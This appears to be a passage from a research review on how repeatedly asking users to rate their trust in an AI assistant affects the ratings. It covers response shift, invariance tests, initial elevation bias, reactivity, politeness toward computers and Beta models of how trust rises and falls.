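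*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used statistical method that connects these processes to the item model. The method treats a changed intercept or error variance as recalibration, a loading that becomes larger or smaller as reprioritisation, and a loading that is zero at some times but not at others as reconceptualisation. These labels are conventions, and another method in the same review treats a changed loading as recalibration. Researchers can therefore tell from such changes that an item has started to work differently, but not what went on in people's minds.

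Sawatzky and colleagues found that 130 of 150 health studies had detected at least one response shift, but that only 16 per cent of the 4,868 individual tests had detected one. The median size of recalibration was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. In McGrath and colleagues' study of the phone-plan assistant, the standard deviation of trust within each group was about 1.24 points, so recalibration of that size would change scores by 0.25 to 0.37 points. That is larger than the likely effect of measurement error, which would rarely change the average score of 100 users by as much as 0.14 points.

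The medians are probably higher than the usual effect. Sawatzky and colleagues could determine sizes for only 1,130 of the effects, and 48 per cent of these were detected shifts. Patients also have much more reason to rethink what good health means than Marta has to rethink what reliability means over one evening. But many users know little about how language models fail, and they could learn a lot from a single invented source.

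### When a change of meaning is a finding

Jonas's change from "always online" to "tells the truth" makes a comparison between his ratings invalid, but it may be the most important thing that happened to him in the conversation, because he has learned what kind of mistake the assistant makes. A researcher who studies how people come to understand AI would want to report this, just as a doctor would want to know that a patient had learned to recognise the symptoms of an illness. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* describes patients who had never thought of bodily symptoms as part of depression and who, during treatment, begin to include them in what they mean by the word.

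It is an error to report reconceptualisation as a change in the amount of trust. If Jonas was rating the assistant's availability when he answered 6 and its truthfulness when he later answered 3, the three-point drop doesn't measure a change in either. His opinion of its truthfulness might even have risen, if he had one before.

The later meaning may be the one the researcher intended. If the researcher wrote "reliable" to ask about correct answers, Jonas's later rating of 3 is the better measure. Adjusting it to fit his original meaning would remove the part of his answer that reflects what he learned.

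Jonas's drop from 6 to 3 could reflect recalibration or a loss of trust in the assistant. To report recalibration as a finding, a researcher needs evidence besides the ratings, such as Jonas's own explanation of his answers at each prompt. Without that, the researcher could attribute almost any awkward result to users having learned something.

### Tests of trust scales over time

Some trust scales have passed tests of invariance over time. Robbins (2024), in *An Empirical Comparison of Four Generalized Trust Scales*, tested four measures of people's trust in others generally and judged all four acceptable on test–retest reliability and longitudinal invariance. Two of them did not work equally well across gender, race, education and age groups, so a scale can apparently keep its meaning over time without having the same meaning for everyone. These results may not carry over to AI assistants,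 because general trust in other people is fairly stable, while a user may see an assistant invent a citation between one questionnaire and the next.

The evidence on political trust is less reassuring. *Trust in American Government* analyses questions that American election surveys asked between 1964 and 2008. The questions kept the same basic factor structure, but the thresholds for two of them moved. A threshold is the level of trust at which a person is expected to switch from one answer to the next, and it takes the place of the intercept when there are only a few answer options. The thresholds moved most for the question about whether the government wastes tax money, so equally trusting citizens could have been expected to answer it differently in different years.

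These surveys sampled different people over 44 years, so they can't show how quickly one person's interpretation might change. They do show that an item can still belong in a scale when answers to it are no longer comparable. *Evaluating Measurement Invariance for Social and Political Trust in Western Europe* (2013) compares rankings of seven countries by raw trust scores with rankings by estimates from the measurement model, and warns that raw scores can be inaccurate when invariance fails.

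*Adopting Information Systems at Work* covers a situation closer to that of someone starting to use an assistant. Employees of a German university rated their trust in new invoice software a month before its launch, shortly after first use, and five and ten months after the launch. Full scalar invariance failed because two of the trust scale's three items had different intercepts before the launch than after it. One asked how heavily employees relied on the software, and the other how comfortable they were relying on it. This makes sense, because employees couldn't yet rely on software they hadn't used.

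The model fitted well once the researchers let those two intercepts vary. But this leaves only "I completely trust the system" to connect the first survey with the later ones, so any estimate of how much trust changed at launch depends on this item having kept its meaning. The data can't confirm that, because they would look the same whether the other two items shifted in one direction or this one shifted in the other. A researcher who asks Marta about reliance before and after her first question would face the same problem.

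Tests over time are rarer for AI. Sun and colleagues tested their generative AI scale across groups and found that the intercepts were only partly equal between Chinese and American users. *Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks* reports that another scale worked equivalently in two tasks, which is encouraging for conversations that change topic. Neither study tested whether a scale keeps its meaning as users gain experience. Such tests are rare partly because most studies measure trust only once. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) found a single measurement in 88 of the 128 most-cited articles.

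In *How trust prospectively predicts perceived fairness and learning motivation*, Fu, Ouyang and Wu (2026) tested invariance over time for trust in an AI assistant. They surveyed 450 Chinese undergraduates three times, at four-week intervals, about the AI teaching assistants they used. Fifteen items covered ability, benevolence and integrity, including whether the assistant "genuinely cares about helping me achieve my learning goals". The CFI fell by 0.003 at the metric step and 0.006 at the scalar step, so the questionnaire passed both. They didn't test strict invariance.

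This result is only modest evidence that the questions kept their meaning. The test covered 35 items at once, including 20 about fairness and motivation, and a shift in one or two trust items would hardly affect the fit of such a large model. The chi-square statistic of the starting model is exactly the sum of the statistics from three separate analyses, one for each survey. This suggests that the test treated the three surveys as if different students had answered them, which usually makes shifts harder to detect. The students had also already spent at least a month on courses that used the assistants, so they may have learned what to expect of them before the first survey.

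The result also depends on the limit for passing, which varies between studies. *The Maintenance and Collapse of Sense of Order*, a study of Chinese youth that included a measure of trust, set the limit at 0.02 and so accepted a fall in CFI of 0.019 at the scalar step. *Within-person reciprocal processes between AI feedback literacy and agentic engagement*, which tested a scale for how well students understand and judge feedback from AI, counted a fall of 0.017 as a failure and let two intercepts vary.

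No published study appears to have tested whether any trust scale keeps its meaning within a single conversation with an AI assistant. Fu and colleagues' result makes it more plausible that experienced users interpret the items consistently from month to month. It is weak evidence about whether new users interpret them consistently over ten minutes, for example when they first catch the assistant inventing a source.

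### Items that don't seem to apply to a machine

Some items may have no clear meaning for a user at the first prompt but gain one later. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, gave people trust questionnaires about robots with two extra options, one for items that didn't apply to the robot in question and one for items that didn't apply to robots in general.

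In the first study, 78 people read about a robot that guides a visitor through an office building. It enters the wrong room and spins in circles, and when a fire breaks out later, it beckons the visitor away from a glowing exit sign. Each participant answered one questionnaire. The 21 people who received the items on sincerity and ethics from Ullman and Malle's scale marked an average of 34 per cent of them as not applicable to robots in general. The average was 7 per cent for the items on capability and reliability. Nearly half of those asked said "principled" didn't apply to any robot.

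The second study added a story about a humanoid robot that plays a computer game against the reader. The robot promises not to use a power that immobilises its opponent, uses it anyway, and apologises for pressing the wrong button. Participants who had the additional options marked 4 per cent of the sincerity and ethics items as not applicable to robots in general if they read this story, and 19 per cent if they read the fire story.

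Different people read the two stories, so the study doesn't show anyone changing their mind. But whether honesty applies to robots in general shouldn't depend on which robot a person has just read about. The game robot looked human, spoke and broke a promise, and the study can't show which of these affected people's answers. An AI assistant speaks from the start, though users may not think about its honesty until it apologises or makes something up.

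Most questionnaires don't let people say that an item doesn't apply. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues found that the items people most often rejected also received more answers of "neither agree nor disagree", or more answers of 0 on a percentage scale. Marta might therefore give "principled" a 4 at the first prompt because the word makes no sense to her as a description of a computer program. If she gives it a 2 after the invented leaflet, her opinion hasn't fallen by two points, because she had no opinion before.

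People who do answer such items can have similar ideas about machines but give opposite ratings. Some participants reasoned that a robot can't lie and rated it as highly honest. Others gave it low ratings because they reasoned that it has no feelings, and some thought about whoever had programmed it. If Marta used the first argument at one prompt and the second at the next, her rating would drop sharply even though her expectations of the assistant hadn't changed.

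The overall scores were more robust. Average ratings were about the same whether people had to answer every item or could mark items as inapplicable. In the fire story, the average on the sincerity and ethics items was 4.03 in both groups. This is encouraging for comparisons of group averages, but each group had only about 30 people, who gave their ratings after a single story. Their averages can't show what happens when one person starts to take an item seriously halfway through a conversation.

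### Answering the same item many times

The meaning of the questions may also drift when nothing notable happens, because people keep answering them. Stone and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Knowles and colleagues that used an anxiety questionnaire. Within a single sitting, people learned what the questionnaire was about and began to apply a higher standard before agreeing that an item described them. Their reported anxiety would then fall even if their actual anxiety stayed the same.

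This differs from tiredness or an unusually high first answer, which can change ratings without changing what the question means to the person. It is unknown whether the same drift occurs with trust items, but it seems possible because few people have thought carefully about what it would mean for a chatbot to be "dependable" before researchers repeatedly ask them about it.

If it does occur, its effect on the score will depend on how the items are worded. Suppose that by the tenth prompt users require more before they agree with any statement about the assistant, and every rating falls by 0.3 points. The three-item version of Jian's scale has only positive statements, so its average will fall by 0.3. The twelve-item version also has five negative statements, which are reverse-scored, so lower ratings on them raise the score and offset most of the fall. Its average will change by only (7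 × −0.3 + 5 × 0.3) / 12, or −0.05.

Researchers who keep the trust and distrust scores separate would see both fall by 0.3. A real loss of trust should normally lower the trust score and either raise the distrust score or leave it unchanged, so a fall in both would be a reason to suspect that users' standards had changed. It wouldn't prove that they had, because users who had started choosing low numbers without reading the statements would produce the same pattern.

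## How being asked about trust alters the answers

Being asked repeatedly can itself also change a user's answers, an effect psychologists call reactivity. The questions might change Marta's trust. She may not have thought about the assistant's honesty until an item used the word "deceptive", and afterwards read every reply with more suspicion. The questions might change only her reports, for example if she trusts the assistant as much as before but taps the same number each time to get back to her tax return. They might also change what she does. If she expects a question about reliability, she might check the filing deadline against the letter from the tax office, which she wouldn't otherwise have opened.

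If being asked about trust changes only what Marta reports, her ratings are inaccurate. If it changes her trust or her behaviour, the ratings can be accurate and still mislead a researcher, because she is no longer like users who are never asked. Suppose she checks the deadline only because of the prompt and finds that it is wrong. Her trust falls, but a user at home who never saw the prompt would still believe the date.

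Stone and colleagues point out that researchers need an objective measure of what people are reporting to tell a real change from a change in reporting, and that they rarely have one for internal states. No device measures trust, so most of the evidence on reactivity comes from studies of mood, symptoms and exercise.

### First answers tend to be too high

For more than fifty years, researchers have noticed that people report fewer symptoms and less distress the second time they answer a questionnaire. The first answers might be too high, the later ones too low, or answering might make people feel better. To find out, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues, in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, randomly assigned people to start answering on different days, then compared newcomers with people who had already been answering for some time. Both groups should feel about the same on any given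 day, so a difference between their answers must come from the earlier questions.

Shrout and colleagues' first study followed American law graduates and their partners around the bar exam. A group of 393 couples kept a diary twice a day for 44 days, starting five weeks before the exam. Smaller groups gave their first answers two weeks before the exam, the day before it or a week after it. A week after the exam, most of the newcomers were on holiday, yet the graduates among them reported much more morning anxiety than the diary keepers (d = 0.84) and more physical symptoms (d = 0.88). People on holiday after an exam seem unlikely to be so anxious, which counts against the explanation that the newcomers' answers were accurate and keeping a diary had made the others calmer. The diary keepers had also reported more anxiety on their first day than a week later, although the exam was a week closer.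 Shrout and colleagues concluded that first answers are too high, and called this initial elevation.

The effect varied by day and by measure. On the day before the exam, graduates new to the diary reported similar anxiety to those already keeping one. Across all the graduate comparisons, the median effect was 0.54 for anxiety and physical symptoms, 0.07 for vigour and zero for hours of study. In the second study, pre-medical students started their diaries on one of seven days before a science exam. Their first reports of morning anxiety were again too high (d = 0.56), but so were those of evening vigour (0.38) and study time (0.43).

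A bias of this size can distort the apparent effect of an event. In the second study, physical symptoms fell by 0.18 standard deviations from the day before the exam to the day after. Shrout and colleagues calculated that the fall would have looked almost three times as large if everyone had given their first report on the day before the exam. A researcher who uses the first trust rating as the baseline and then has the assistant make a mistake runs the same risk.

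Two further studies tested possible causes. In one, first-year students and their roommates both reported on the student's distress. The roommates' reports also started high, which suggests that the students' own feelings weren't the cause. The other tested whether people treat repeated questionnaires as a single conversation, telling everything at the start and adding only what is new later. Some students took part in one two-week diary study, and others in two one-week studies that seemed unrelated. If this explanation were right, reports should have started high again in the second one-week study, but the comparison didn't support the explanation.

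Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Self-Reports*, ran three larger experiments with 5,285 people from an online panel. They recruited everyone at once and randomly assigned people to answer either twice or only on the second occasion. In the first experiment, where the occasions were a day apart, people answering for the first time on the second occasion reported more anxiety (d = 0.33), more negative mood (0.26) and slightly more positive mood (0.13) than those answering again, but about the same vigour (0.04). In the third, where the gap was two weeks, first-time respondents reported slightly more symptoms of anxiety, depression and physical illness over the previous fortnight (0.12 to 0.13).

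The second experiment tested whether answering a survey calms people down. One group rated how serene they felt on both days but rated their anxiety only on the second day. If the first survey had calmed them, they should have been less anxious and more serene than people who joined on the second day, but there was no meaningful difference in either. A real change in feelings is therefore an unlikely explanation. The result also suggests that the elevation occurs when people first answer particular items, so letting users practise on unrelated questions might not remove it. Many of the participants were experienced survey-takers, with a median of 23 earlier surveys in the two experiments that recorded this.

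Two studies found little or no sign of the effect: a diary study of more than 1,200 women by Arslan and colleagues, and a combined analysis of several studies by Cerino and colleagues. Anvari and colleagues reply that some of the women had been in the diary study for several days before they first saw the relevant items, and that Cerino's analysis had no comparison group. Anvari and colleagues also tested personality questions in their second experiment and found no significant elevation. People probably have a more settled idea of their personality than of how anxious they feel this morning.

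Trust in an assistant lies between the two. It can change in minutes, as moods do, but it is a judgement about something outside the person. The roommates' reports suggest that first answers can be inflated for such judgements too. If the pattern for moods carries over, first answers to distrust items such as "I am wary of the system" will be more inflated than first answers to trust items. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on a trust scale.

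Trust scores had a standard deviation of about 1.24 points within McGrath and colleagues' groups. If distrust scores vary about as much, the online effects for positive mood (0.13) and negative mood (0.26) would make first trust scores roughly 0.16 points too high and first distrust scores roughly 0.32 points too high. If an assistant made a mistake between the first and second prompts, the fall in trust would then look about 0.16 points larger than it was, and the rise in distrust about 0.32 points smaller. Without a mistake, both scores would drift down, which also happens when users become stricter about agreeing with any statement.

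The error in Marta's own ratings would hide shifts of this size, but in an average over 100 users they could easily be mistaken for a finding.

### Faster, missing and careless answers

Later answers have their own problems, one being that people respond faster. In a study by Stone and colleagues, 706 American adults answered up to 42 prompts on their phones over a week. Their response times fell by 32 per cent, mostly within the first nine prompts. Other studies have found reductions of more than half.

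By the fifth prompt, Marta knows the wording and where the buttons are, so she can give an equally considered rating in less time. But she may also be answering faster because she has stopped thinking about her rating. In one study that Stone and colleagues describe, extremely fast responses rose from 3 to 8 per cent over 49 prompts in a week. In another, people interviewed after months of prompts said that they had answered quickly to reduce the burden and had drifted towards neutral responses. These studies spread their prompts over days, and it is unclear whether ten prompts in an hour would tire people more or less.

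The effect of careless answers on a trust score depends on how the scale is worded. Suppose Jonas trusts an assistant and would give a 6 to each of Jian's seven positive statements and a 2 to each of the five negative ones. After reverse-scoring, his average is 6. If he later gets bored and ticks 6 for all twelve statements, his average becomes (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12, or 4.33. His score has fallen by 1.67 points, about twice the smallest detectable change for that scale, although his trust is the same.

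All the statements on the three-item version are positive, so ticking 6 three times gives Jonas the right score. But he may go on ticking 6 after his trust has changed, and a researcher could not tell from the ratings that he had stopped reading. Memory makes this more likely. Anvari and colleagues suspect that some people in their second experiment repeated ratings they remembered from the day before, and Marta has only a few minutes between ratings to forget hers.

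Users can also skip prompts. Stone and colleagues found that response rates fell over time in some studies, and warn that a substantial increase in missing answers can distort trends. The risk is greater when people skip prompts because of what the researcher is measuring. Suppose that after a mistake 80 users rate the assistant 5 and 20 rate it 2, for an average of 4.4. If those 20 give up and close the window, the average at the next prompt will be 5.0, and trust will appear to have recovered even though nobody has changed their mind.

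A high response rate doesn't rule out carelessness. In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of nine clinical studies in which a total of 454 participants kept answering about 80 per cent of prompts, but their answers became more careless and less varied.

### "This answer" or "so far"

In their own study, Toledo and colleagues could compare repeated self-reports with an objective record, which is rarely possible. For a week, 315 American adults wore a motion sensor on one thigh and received five prompts a day asking how many minutes they had spent sitting or being active. The researchers randomly assigned 148 of them to report on the previous 120 minutes and 167 on the previous 5 minutes. Participants answered 93 per cent of the prompts.

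People in both groups reported more activity and less sitting than the sensors recorded. Some of this gap is a matter of definition, since the sensors counted only stepping as activity. A constant gap wouldn't matter much for tracking change, so Toledo and colleagues looked at whether it shifted during the week. The table shows how many minutes per hour the reports were above or below the sensor readings:

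| Day | Activity, last 120 minutes | Activity, last 5 minutes | Sitting, last 120 minutes | Sitting, last 5 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | +15.2 | +20.5 | −8.0 | −2.6 |
| Fourth | +11.9 | +20.0 | −5.5 | −4.4 |
| Seventh | +13.6 | +18.8 | −6.3 | −2.8 |

Among people who recalled 120 minutes, the gaps between reports and sensor readings narrowed by the middle of the week and then widened a little. The sensor readings stayed fairly steady, so the change came from how people reported their behaviour. Toledo and colleagues detected no such change among people who recalled 5 minutes, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant for both activity and sitting.

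They suggest that people may at first have exaggerated how active they were to look good, or changed their idea of what counts as activity, and that fatigue may explain the later rebound. They didn't measure any of these directly.

The groups differed less clearly than the labels "drift" and "no drift" suggest. By the seventh day, the gap for activity had shrunk by a similar amount in both groups, 1.5 minutes in the 120-minute group and 1.7 minutes in the 5-minute group, although the reports had changed differently over the seven days. The estimates for the 5-minute group were also less precise, which makes drift harder to detect.

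If the result carries over to trust, ratings for "How much do you trust this answer?" should be less likely to drift than ratings for "How much has the assistant earned your trust so far?" The first question is about an answer the user has just read. For the second, she has to remember earlier answers and decide how much each one counts, and she could do this differently from one prompt to the next.

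The analogy has several weaknesses. The study's window was always 120 minutes, while "so far" covers one reply at the first prompt and ten at the last. Participants had to add up minutes of observable behaviour, but Marta can say how much she trusts the assistant now without reviewing the conversation. The sensors also measured roughly the same thing as the reports, so they could be used to check them. An assistant's accuracy can't be used to check reports of trust in this way, because the gap between trust and accuracy could change when the user's beliefs change, even if she reports those beliefs faithfully.

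Research on initial elevation also shows that a short window isn't always safer. Anvari and colleagues found a larger elevation when people rated their mood at that moment than when they reported symptoms over the past two weeks, although the experiments differed in other ways. In any case, a researcher measuring trust in the assistant can't ask only about its individual answers.

### Asking can help a user form an opinion

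Before the first prompt, Marta may not have a definite level of trust to report. Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024), in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, found a similar effect for moods. They prompted 313 students either three or nine times a day for a week. To measure emotional clarity, they also asked students in both groups three times a day how easy it had been to rate their mood and how certain they were of the rating.

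Clarity rose by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale over the week, while the moods themselves showed no overall trend. The increase didn't differ significantly between the groups. Three prompts a day may have been enough to produce the whole effect, but the study had no group that answered less often, so it can't show that the prompts caused the increase. For the same reason, an experiment that compared asking about trust after every reply with asking after every third reply could find no difference even if both schedules changed people's answers.

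If something similar happens with trust, Marta's first ratings may be partly guesswork, and her later ones may reflect an opinion she formed by answering. Her ratings would then contain less error as the conversation went on, even if her average didn't change. A researcher who estimated the error from the early prompts would overestimate it for the later ones.

People don't always seem to want to judge a machine after every step. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), participants could move a trust slider whenever they liked while a robot picked up and stowed four objects per trial. Most ratings came during the fourth object. The researchers took this to mean that people wanted to see more evidence first, though the end of a trial may also have been a convenient moment. Either way, a compulsory question after each reply may produce judgements that users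 would otherwise put off.

Making one judgement can affect the next. White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, describe experiments in which people saw pairs of opposites, such as a trustworthy and an untrustworthy celebrity face. They always rated the second face, but only sometimes the first. When they had rated the first, they rated the second more extremely, so that a trustworthy face seemed more trustworthy and an untrustworthy one less so. White and colleagues found the same pattern in four experiments with opinion surveys in 84 organisations, with 868 people in all.

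On this evidence, Marta might rate the wrong deadline lower after rating the good answer about the laptop than after only reading it. Ratings after every reply would then swing more than the opinions of someone who had the same conversation without being asked for ratings. But the faces belonged to different people, whereas Marta is rating the same assistant each time. She may want to appear consistent, which would make her ratings swing less.

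The number of judgements can also affect how people weigh evidence. According to an older model by Hogarth and Einhorn, which White and colleagues discuss, people tend to give more weight to the latest piece of evidence when they judge after each one, but can give more weight to the earliest when they judge only at the end. Two users could therefore have identical conversations and finish with different levels of trust because one answered ten trust questions and the other only one.

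Questions within a single prompt can also influence one another. White and colleagues describe a Gallup poll in which 50 per cent of people said Bill Clinton was honest when asked about him first, but 57 per cent did when they had just been asked the same question about Al Gore. Gore's figure was 68 per cent when he came first and 60 per cent when he came second. Asking Marta whether she trusts her accountant could similarly shift her next answer about the assistant.

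No published experiment seems to have randomly varied how often people answer questions about their trust in a machine, though one could be easy to miss in a literature this large. The closest is probably *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (Humr and Canan, 2024), in which 192 people looked at images that an AI had supposedly labelled. One group had to agree or disagree with each label, and the other only had to acknowledge it. After a wait of 5 to 35 seconds, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to delegate the decision to AI in future.

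Humr and Canan counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate. At six of the seven waiting times, people who had judged the label were 1 to 5 percentage points more likely to delegate than people who hadn't. At the seventh, they were half a point less likely. With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance. The experiment also varied whether people judged the AI's advice, not whether they answered questions about trust. Still, it makes it plausible that asking people for a judgement can make them more willing to depend on an AI, even when its labels are right only 48 per cent of the time, as they were here without the participants knowing.

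### Whether asking changes what people do

Health studies give mixed evidence on whether being studied changes people's behaviour. Toledo and colleagues cite research by Arigo and König in which women at raised risk of heart disease took about 800 more steps on the first day of a ten-day study than on later days. In their own study, Toledo and colleagues saw little sign that activity changed over the week. They had no group without prompts, so they couldn't rule out that people were more active than usual throughout.

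Cajita, Rathbun and colleagues (2023), in *Examining reactivity to intensive longitudinal ecological momentary assessment*, followed 132 people in a weight-loss programme who answered an average of 1,062 randomly timed prompts each over a year. Many of the questions were about eating. People who answered more prompts didn't change their reported eating habits any more or less than people who answered fewer. But all of them were also recording their food every day for the programme, so the questions may have drawn little extra attention to eating. Trust questions could have more influence on someone who had never thought of checking an assistant's answers.

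Researchers don't seem to have studied whether trust questions lead users to check more. Any effect probably depends on the wording. "How likely is this deadline to be right?" points Marta to a claim she can look up, whereas "I am confident in the assistant" doesn't identify anything to check. Timing matters too, because a question asked before she decides whether to use an answer can affect that decision, while one asked afterwards can affect only how she treats the next answer.

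### When the assistant asks about itself

Researchers can ask about trust in a separate form or have the assistant ask. The second option is convenient, but people may hesitate to criticise someone who asks for feedback on their own work. In a 1999 paper, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney described tests of whether people extend this courtesy to computers.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes a study in which students worked through facts about American culture on a desktop computer and then took a test. The computer marked the test and praised its own teaching. The students then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. The average rating on a nine-point scale was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. Answers on the same computer also varied less, which the researchers took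 as a sign of white lies. Each group had only ten students, and studies that small often exaggerate an effect.

Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, using the original script. The answers averaged 5.7 in both rooms, and those given on the same computer were no more alike than those given on a different one. With this many people, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference as large as the original one, but a rough calculation shows that it could not rule out a politeness effect of up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

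Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat a machine socially only while that kind of machine is new to them. She also suggests that participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both. Both averages are close to the original "polite" score, which fits that idea, but students in 2022 might have rated the same tutoring differently anyway.

Studies with other machines have had mixed results. Heyselaar lists studies that found social responses to a voice-activated navigation system, to Amazon's Alexa and to a lost robot asking for help, and others that found none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Are People Polite to Computers?* lists one attempt to repeat the 1999 study. Leichtmann and Nitsch made that attempt in 2020, using robots, and didn't find the effect.

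Users of AI assistants could be more or less polite than the people in Nass's experiment. The computer in that experiment never called itself "I" and showed no emotion, while an assistant constantly says "I" and may apologise as if it felt sorry, which gives users more reason to be polite. But if the politeness depends on novelty, people who use an assistant every day may have stopped being polite to it.

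Suppose Marta's assistant apologises for the wrong deadline and then asks, "How much do you trust me now?" If she adds a point out of courtesy every time she is asked, her change scores won't be affected, but if she starts adding it only after the apology, it will look like part of her recovery from 3 to 5. Repeated questions could also help her work out what she thinks of the assistant, as the students became surer of their moods. She might then grow surer that she doesn't trust it but still give it a 5 out of courtesy.

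To measure the politeness, a researcher could randomly have the same question come from the assistant or from a separate form, with a note that the assistant won't see the answer. Keeping the answer from the assistant also matters because if Marta types her rating into the chat, it becomes part of the text from which the assistant produces its next reply. A 3 might lead to another apology or a more cautious answer, and she would then be rating behavior that her previous rating had helped to change.

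## What repeated measurement has found about how trust rises and falls

Marta's ratings of 6, 3 and 5 follow a pattern that researchers have found since the early 1990s. Trust tends to grow while a machine works, drop when it fails, and recover at least partly when it works again. Most of this evidence comes from simulated factories, robots, drones and cars, because few studies have asked people to rate a language model repeatedly.

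### Plants, robots and drones

In one of the first studies, published in 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with partly automatic controls and rate their trust after each trial. Faults lowered their trust, and a long run without faults restored it. Lee and Moray also fitted a model to the ratings. According to Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), it calculated a person's trust from their previous trust, how well the task had gone and whether a fault had occurred.

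In a 2013 experiment, Munjal Desai and colleagues had people work with a robot that was unreliable for part of each run. Participants pressed buttons during the run to report whether their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. When the robot was unreliable early on, the button presses showed a loss of trust that a questionnaire at the end of the run did not show.

Pressing a button to report that trust has risen or fallen takes less effort than filling in a questionnaire, but it doesn't show how far trust has moved. Mistaken presses also stay in the running total, whereas an error in one rating from 1 to 7 doesn't carry over to the next. If the errors are independent, the error in the total is typically five times as large after 25 presses as after one.

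Jessie Yang and colleagues collected many more ratings from each person. Participants steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats, with help from an automatic detector that was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. Each person completed 100 trials in about an hour, and after every trial rated the drones' reliability, their own trust and their own confidence. Most people's trust changed a good deal at first and then settled.

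### A model that counts successes and failures

Guo and Yang used the ratings of 39 of these people to test a model of how trust develops. The model describes a user with two numbers, a and b, which define a Beta distribution, a probability curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If 0 means no trust and 1 means complete trust, then

expected trust = a / (a + b)

A success adds a fixed weight to a, and a failure adds another fixed weight to b. Suppose a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 3. The table shows what one event does to a new user and to a user who has the same level of trust but ten times as much experience behind it:

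| | a | b | Expected trust | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New user | 7 | 3 | 0.70 | |
| After a success | 8 | 3 | 0.73 | +0.03 |
| After a failure | 7 | 6 | 0.54 | −0.16 |
| Experienced user | 70 | 30 | 0.70 | |
| After a success | 71 | 30 | 0.703 | +0.003 |
| After a failure | 70 | 33 | 0.68 | −0.02 |

In the model, ratings settle down because the experienced user's trust hardly changes. After a failure, the new user needs seven successes in a row to get back to 0.70, because (7 + 7) / (13 + 7) = 0.70.

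Guo and Yang predicted each person's ratings from the detector's record, the data of the other 38 people, and the person's own first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. The typical error was 0.072, or a little under half a point on a scale from 1 to 7. Two older models, which Guo and Yang adapted to use the same information, had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. The new model's error was 0.059 with a rating after every second trial and 0.085 with one after every 25th. So when the machine's successes and failures are known, a researcher may be able to ask for ratings much less often and lose little accuracy. It would help to know how well a simpler method would have done, such as assuming that trust stays at the last reported level.

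The model treats each rating as a random draw from the user's current Beta distribution. The draws have a standard deviation of 0.14 for the new user and 0.05 for the experienced user. The sum of a and b therefore controls both how hard it is to change someone's trust and how much their ratings vary by chance. But Jonas might have firm trust after months of use and still give varying ratings because he taps the screen carelessly, and the model has no separate error term for that. It also assumes that the steps on the rating scale are equal and that people use the scale the same way throughout.

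It assumes that the machine's ability stays constant, that each result is either a success or a failure, and that the user learns which it was straight away. These assumptions are harder to meet with an AI assistant. Marta knew the deadline was wrong because she had a letter from the tax office, but she had nothing to check the answer about her laptop against.

In this model, the order of events doesn't affect the final level of trust, because five successes and two failures add the same amounts to a and b in any order. Two studies provide evidence against this. In an experiment on software for moderating online content, people's trust depended on the software's accuracy and on the timing and severity of its errors. When 201 people used a house-hunting assistant in three sessions over a week, their first impressions strongly influenced their later trust.

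The model also fitted some people badly. Guo and Yang sorted the 39 participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" behaved roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" gave ratings that swung up and down, and "disbelievers" gave very low ratings almost throughout. An oscillator's trust may really be unstable, or the ratings may contain a lot of error. Since each person gave only one trust rating per trial, it is hard to tell which.

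### Why falls look bigger than rises

Researchers often say that trust is easier to lose than to gain. Guo and Yang's results support this, because failures had a larger weight than successes for most participants. But a larger fall doesn't by itself show that a person gives failures more weight. If both weights are 1, a success raises the new user's trust by only 0.03 while a failure lowers it by 0.06, because trust of 0.70 has more room to fall than to rise.

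An even simpler reason to expect large falls is that the assistant is wrong less often than it is right. Suppose it is right nine times out of ten, and a user's trust rating rises after each right answer and falls after each wrong one. If the rating stays about level over many answers, the rises and falls must roughly cancel out, so the average fall must be about nine times as large as the average rise. This holds for anyone whose trust has settled, however forgiving they are.

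The weights in the Beta model allow for this, but a large weight for failures may partly reflect how people use the scale. In the long run, the model's expected trust settles at a level that depends on the machine's reliability and the ratio of the weights for failures and successes. If a machine is 80 per cent reliable and someone's ratings settle at 0.6, the weight for a failure must be about 2.7 times the weight for a success to fit those ratings. Someone who weighs both equally but avoids high ratings could give the same ratings.

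*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes an experiment with a robot that picked up objects. People with higher trust seemed to lose more of it when the robot failed, and people with lower trust seemed to gain more when it succeeded. Guo and Yang's model also predicts this pattern. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

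Suppose the average trust rating is 5 and its reliability is 0.8. People who give a 7 have, on average, rated slightly above their true level of trust, so their next rating will average 6.6 even if nothing happens. People who give a 3 will average 3.4 the next time. If a failure then lowers everyone's trust by exactly one point, the first group will appear to lose 1.4 points and the second only 0.6. Researchers can avoid this by using one rating to sort people into high and low trust and measuring the change from a different rating, also taken before the failure.

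### An hour in an automated car

Some of the clearest curves of trust over time come from two driving-simulator experiments at a German university. In the first, 31 people rode in a highly automated car that overtook other vehicles seven times. After each manoeuvre, the simulation paused while they filled in a shortened version of Jian's scale. Including the ratings before and after the drive and after two requests to take the wheel, each person rated their trust twelve times in 75 minutes.

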